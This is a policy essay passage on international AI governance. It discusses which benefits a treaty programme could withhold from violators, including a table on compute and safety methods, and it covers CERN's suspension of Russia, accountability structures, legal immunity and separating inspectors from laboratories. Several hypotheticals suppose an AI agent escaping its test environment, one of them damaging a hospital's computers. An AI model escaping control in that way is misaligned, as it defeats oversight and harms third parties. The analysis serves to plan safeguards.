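Withholding safety knowledge as a penalty could endanger the states that withhold it. Suppose a country secretly trains a dangerous model in breach of a treaty, and the other members know a method that would stop the model from escaping its test environment. If they withhold the method, they raise the risk of an accident that could harm them too. The violator may not believe they would do this, so threatening to withhold the method would not deter it much.

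Computing time differs from safety methods because only one user can have a given chip at a time. If the programme takes chips away from a violator, a member that kept its promises can use them and nobody else is worse off, whereas withholding a safety method frees up nothing for anyone else.

| Benefit | Effect on others of withholding it | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | More for compliant members | Withhold after a confirmed breach |
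| Votes, senior posts and new facilities | Little harm | Withhold after a confirmed breach |
| Commercial licences and profits | Little harm | Withhold after a confirmed breach |
| Powerful models | Usually makes others safer | Give only to compliant members with good security |
| Proven safety methods | More risk of accidents | Publish for everyone |
| Warnings about incidents and software flaws | More risk of accidents and attacks | Send to everyone affected, including violators |
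| Tools for checking compliance | Makes violators harder to check | Publish for everyone |
| Attack methods and weapons tests | Usually makes others safer | Restrict for everyone, whether or not they comply |

CERN has already made a similar distinction. It suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and later ended most of its cooperation with Russian institutes. Russian physicists lost the use of the equipment and a place in the experiments, but they can still read CERN's published results.

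Some safety methods also make AI more capable, so giving them to a violator could help it build a more dangerous system. Members could ask whether a method would make the violator's existing systems safer, and whether it would help the violator build more powerful ones. A better way to isolate test machines would easily qualify for sharing, but a training technique that makes an agent both more obedient and much more skilled may not. Members should decide which methods can be shared before anyone is accused of a breach, since afterwards they will be tempted to call every useful result dangerous.

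The benefits that members can safely withhold may not be worth much to the countries that matter most. Suppose a programme lends a member 5,000 AI chips for a year. At the rent of $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, the loan is worth about $88 million. For Kenya, which has no documented role in running the models in the joint tests, that could be a strong reason to join a treaty and obey it. The United States and China have companies with far more chips than that, and neither country would give up a lead in AI to keep the loan. Research access is therefore a good way to attract smaller states, but restraining the leading ones would require stronger penalties.

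### Who would the programme answer to?

A joint programme must also be accountable, because it could itself cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Its AI agents might escape during a test, or its staff might fail to stop thieves from stealing a dangerous model.

The existing organisations are accountable to governments in simple ways. Each institute in the network reports to its own government, and the General Assembly appoints the UN panel's members. This is probably enough accountability for bodies that write reports or run modest tests.

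The European plan has more checks. The institution's managers would report to the members' board every quarter, and the board could replace the executive director. One group of independent experts would carry out audits and publish parts of them, and another would check safety and security. But no outside body would formally oversee the board. Petropoulos and colleagues say the board should serve the citizens of all the member countries, who could hold their own representatives responsible. People in other countries would share the risk but have no representative to hold responsible.

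Brundage would like many countries to influence a project even if its computers are in only a few places. The public would help set the rules for how its AI behaves, and the riskiest decisions would need approval from a wider range of people. Selecting decision-makers at random could also help, because people without a stake in the project have less reason to hide its mistakes. They would need time and expert help to understand what they were approving.

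Legal immunity is a less obvious problem. Organisations that states create by treaty usually can't be sued in national courts. Chatham House counts this among CERN's strengths because it protects scientists from political pressure. But if an AI laboratory had the same immunity and one of its agents escaped control and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital might have no court in which to sue. The founding treaty should therefore waive immunity for such damage and require the laboratory to carry insurance. If the laboratory still couldn't pay, its member states could cover the rest. Under a similar rule in the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a victim claims first from the international organisation that launched the object, and can claim from its member states if the organisation hasn't paid within six months.

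The inspection agency should be separate from any laboratory that builds frontier models. The United States had a commission that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of going easy on the industry, and Congress split it up in 1974. A joint AI project that inspected itself would also be tempted to go easy, especially after its members had spent billions on it. The project should declare its training runs, open its data centres to inspectors and report its accidents on the same terms as any private company. Otherwise, states outside it would have good reason to see it as a way for its members to escape the rules.
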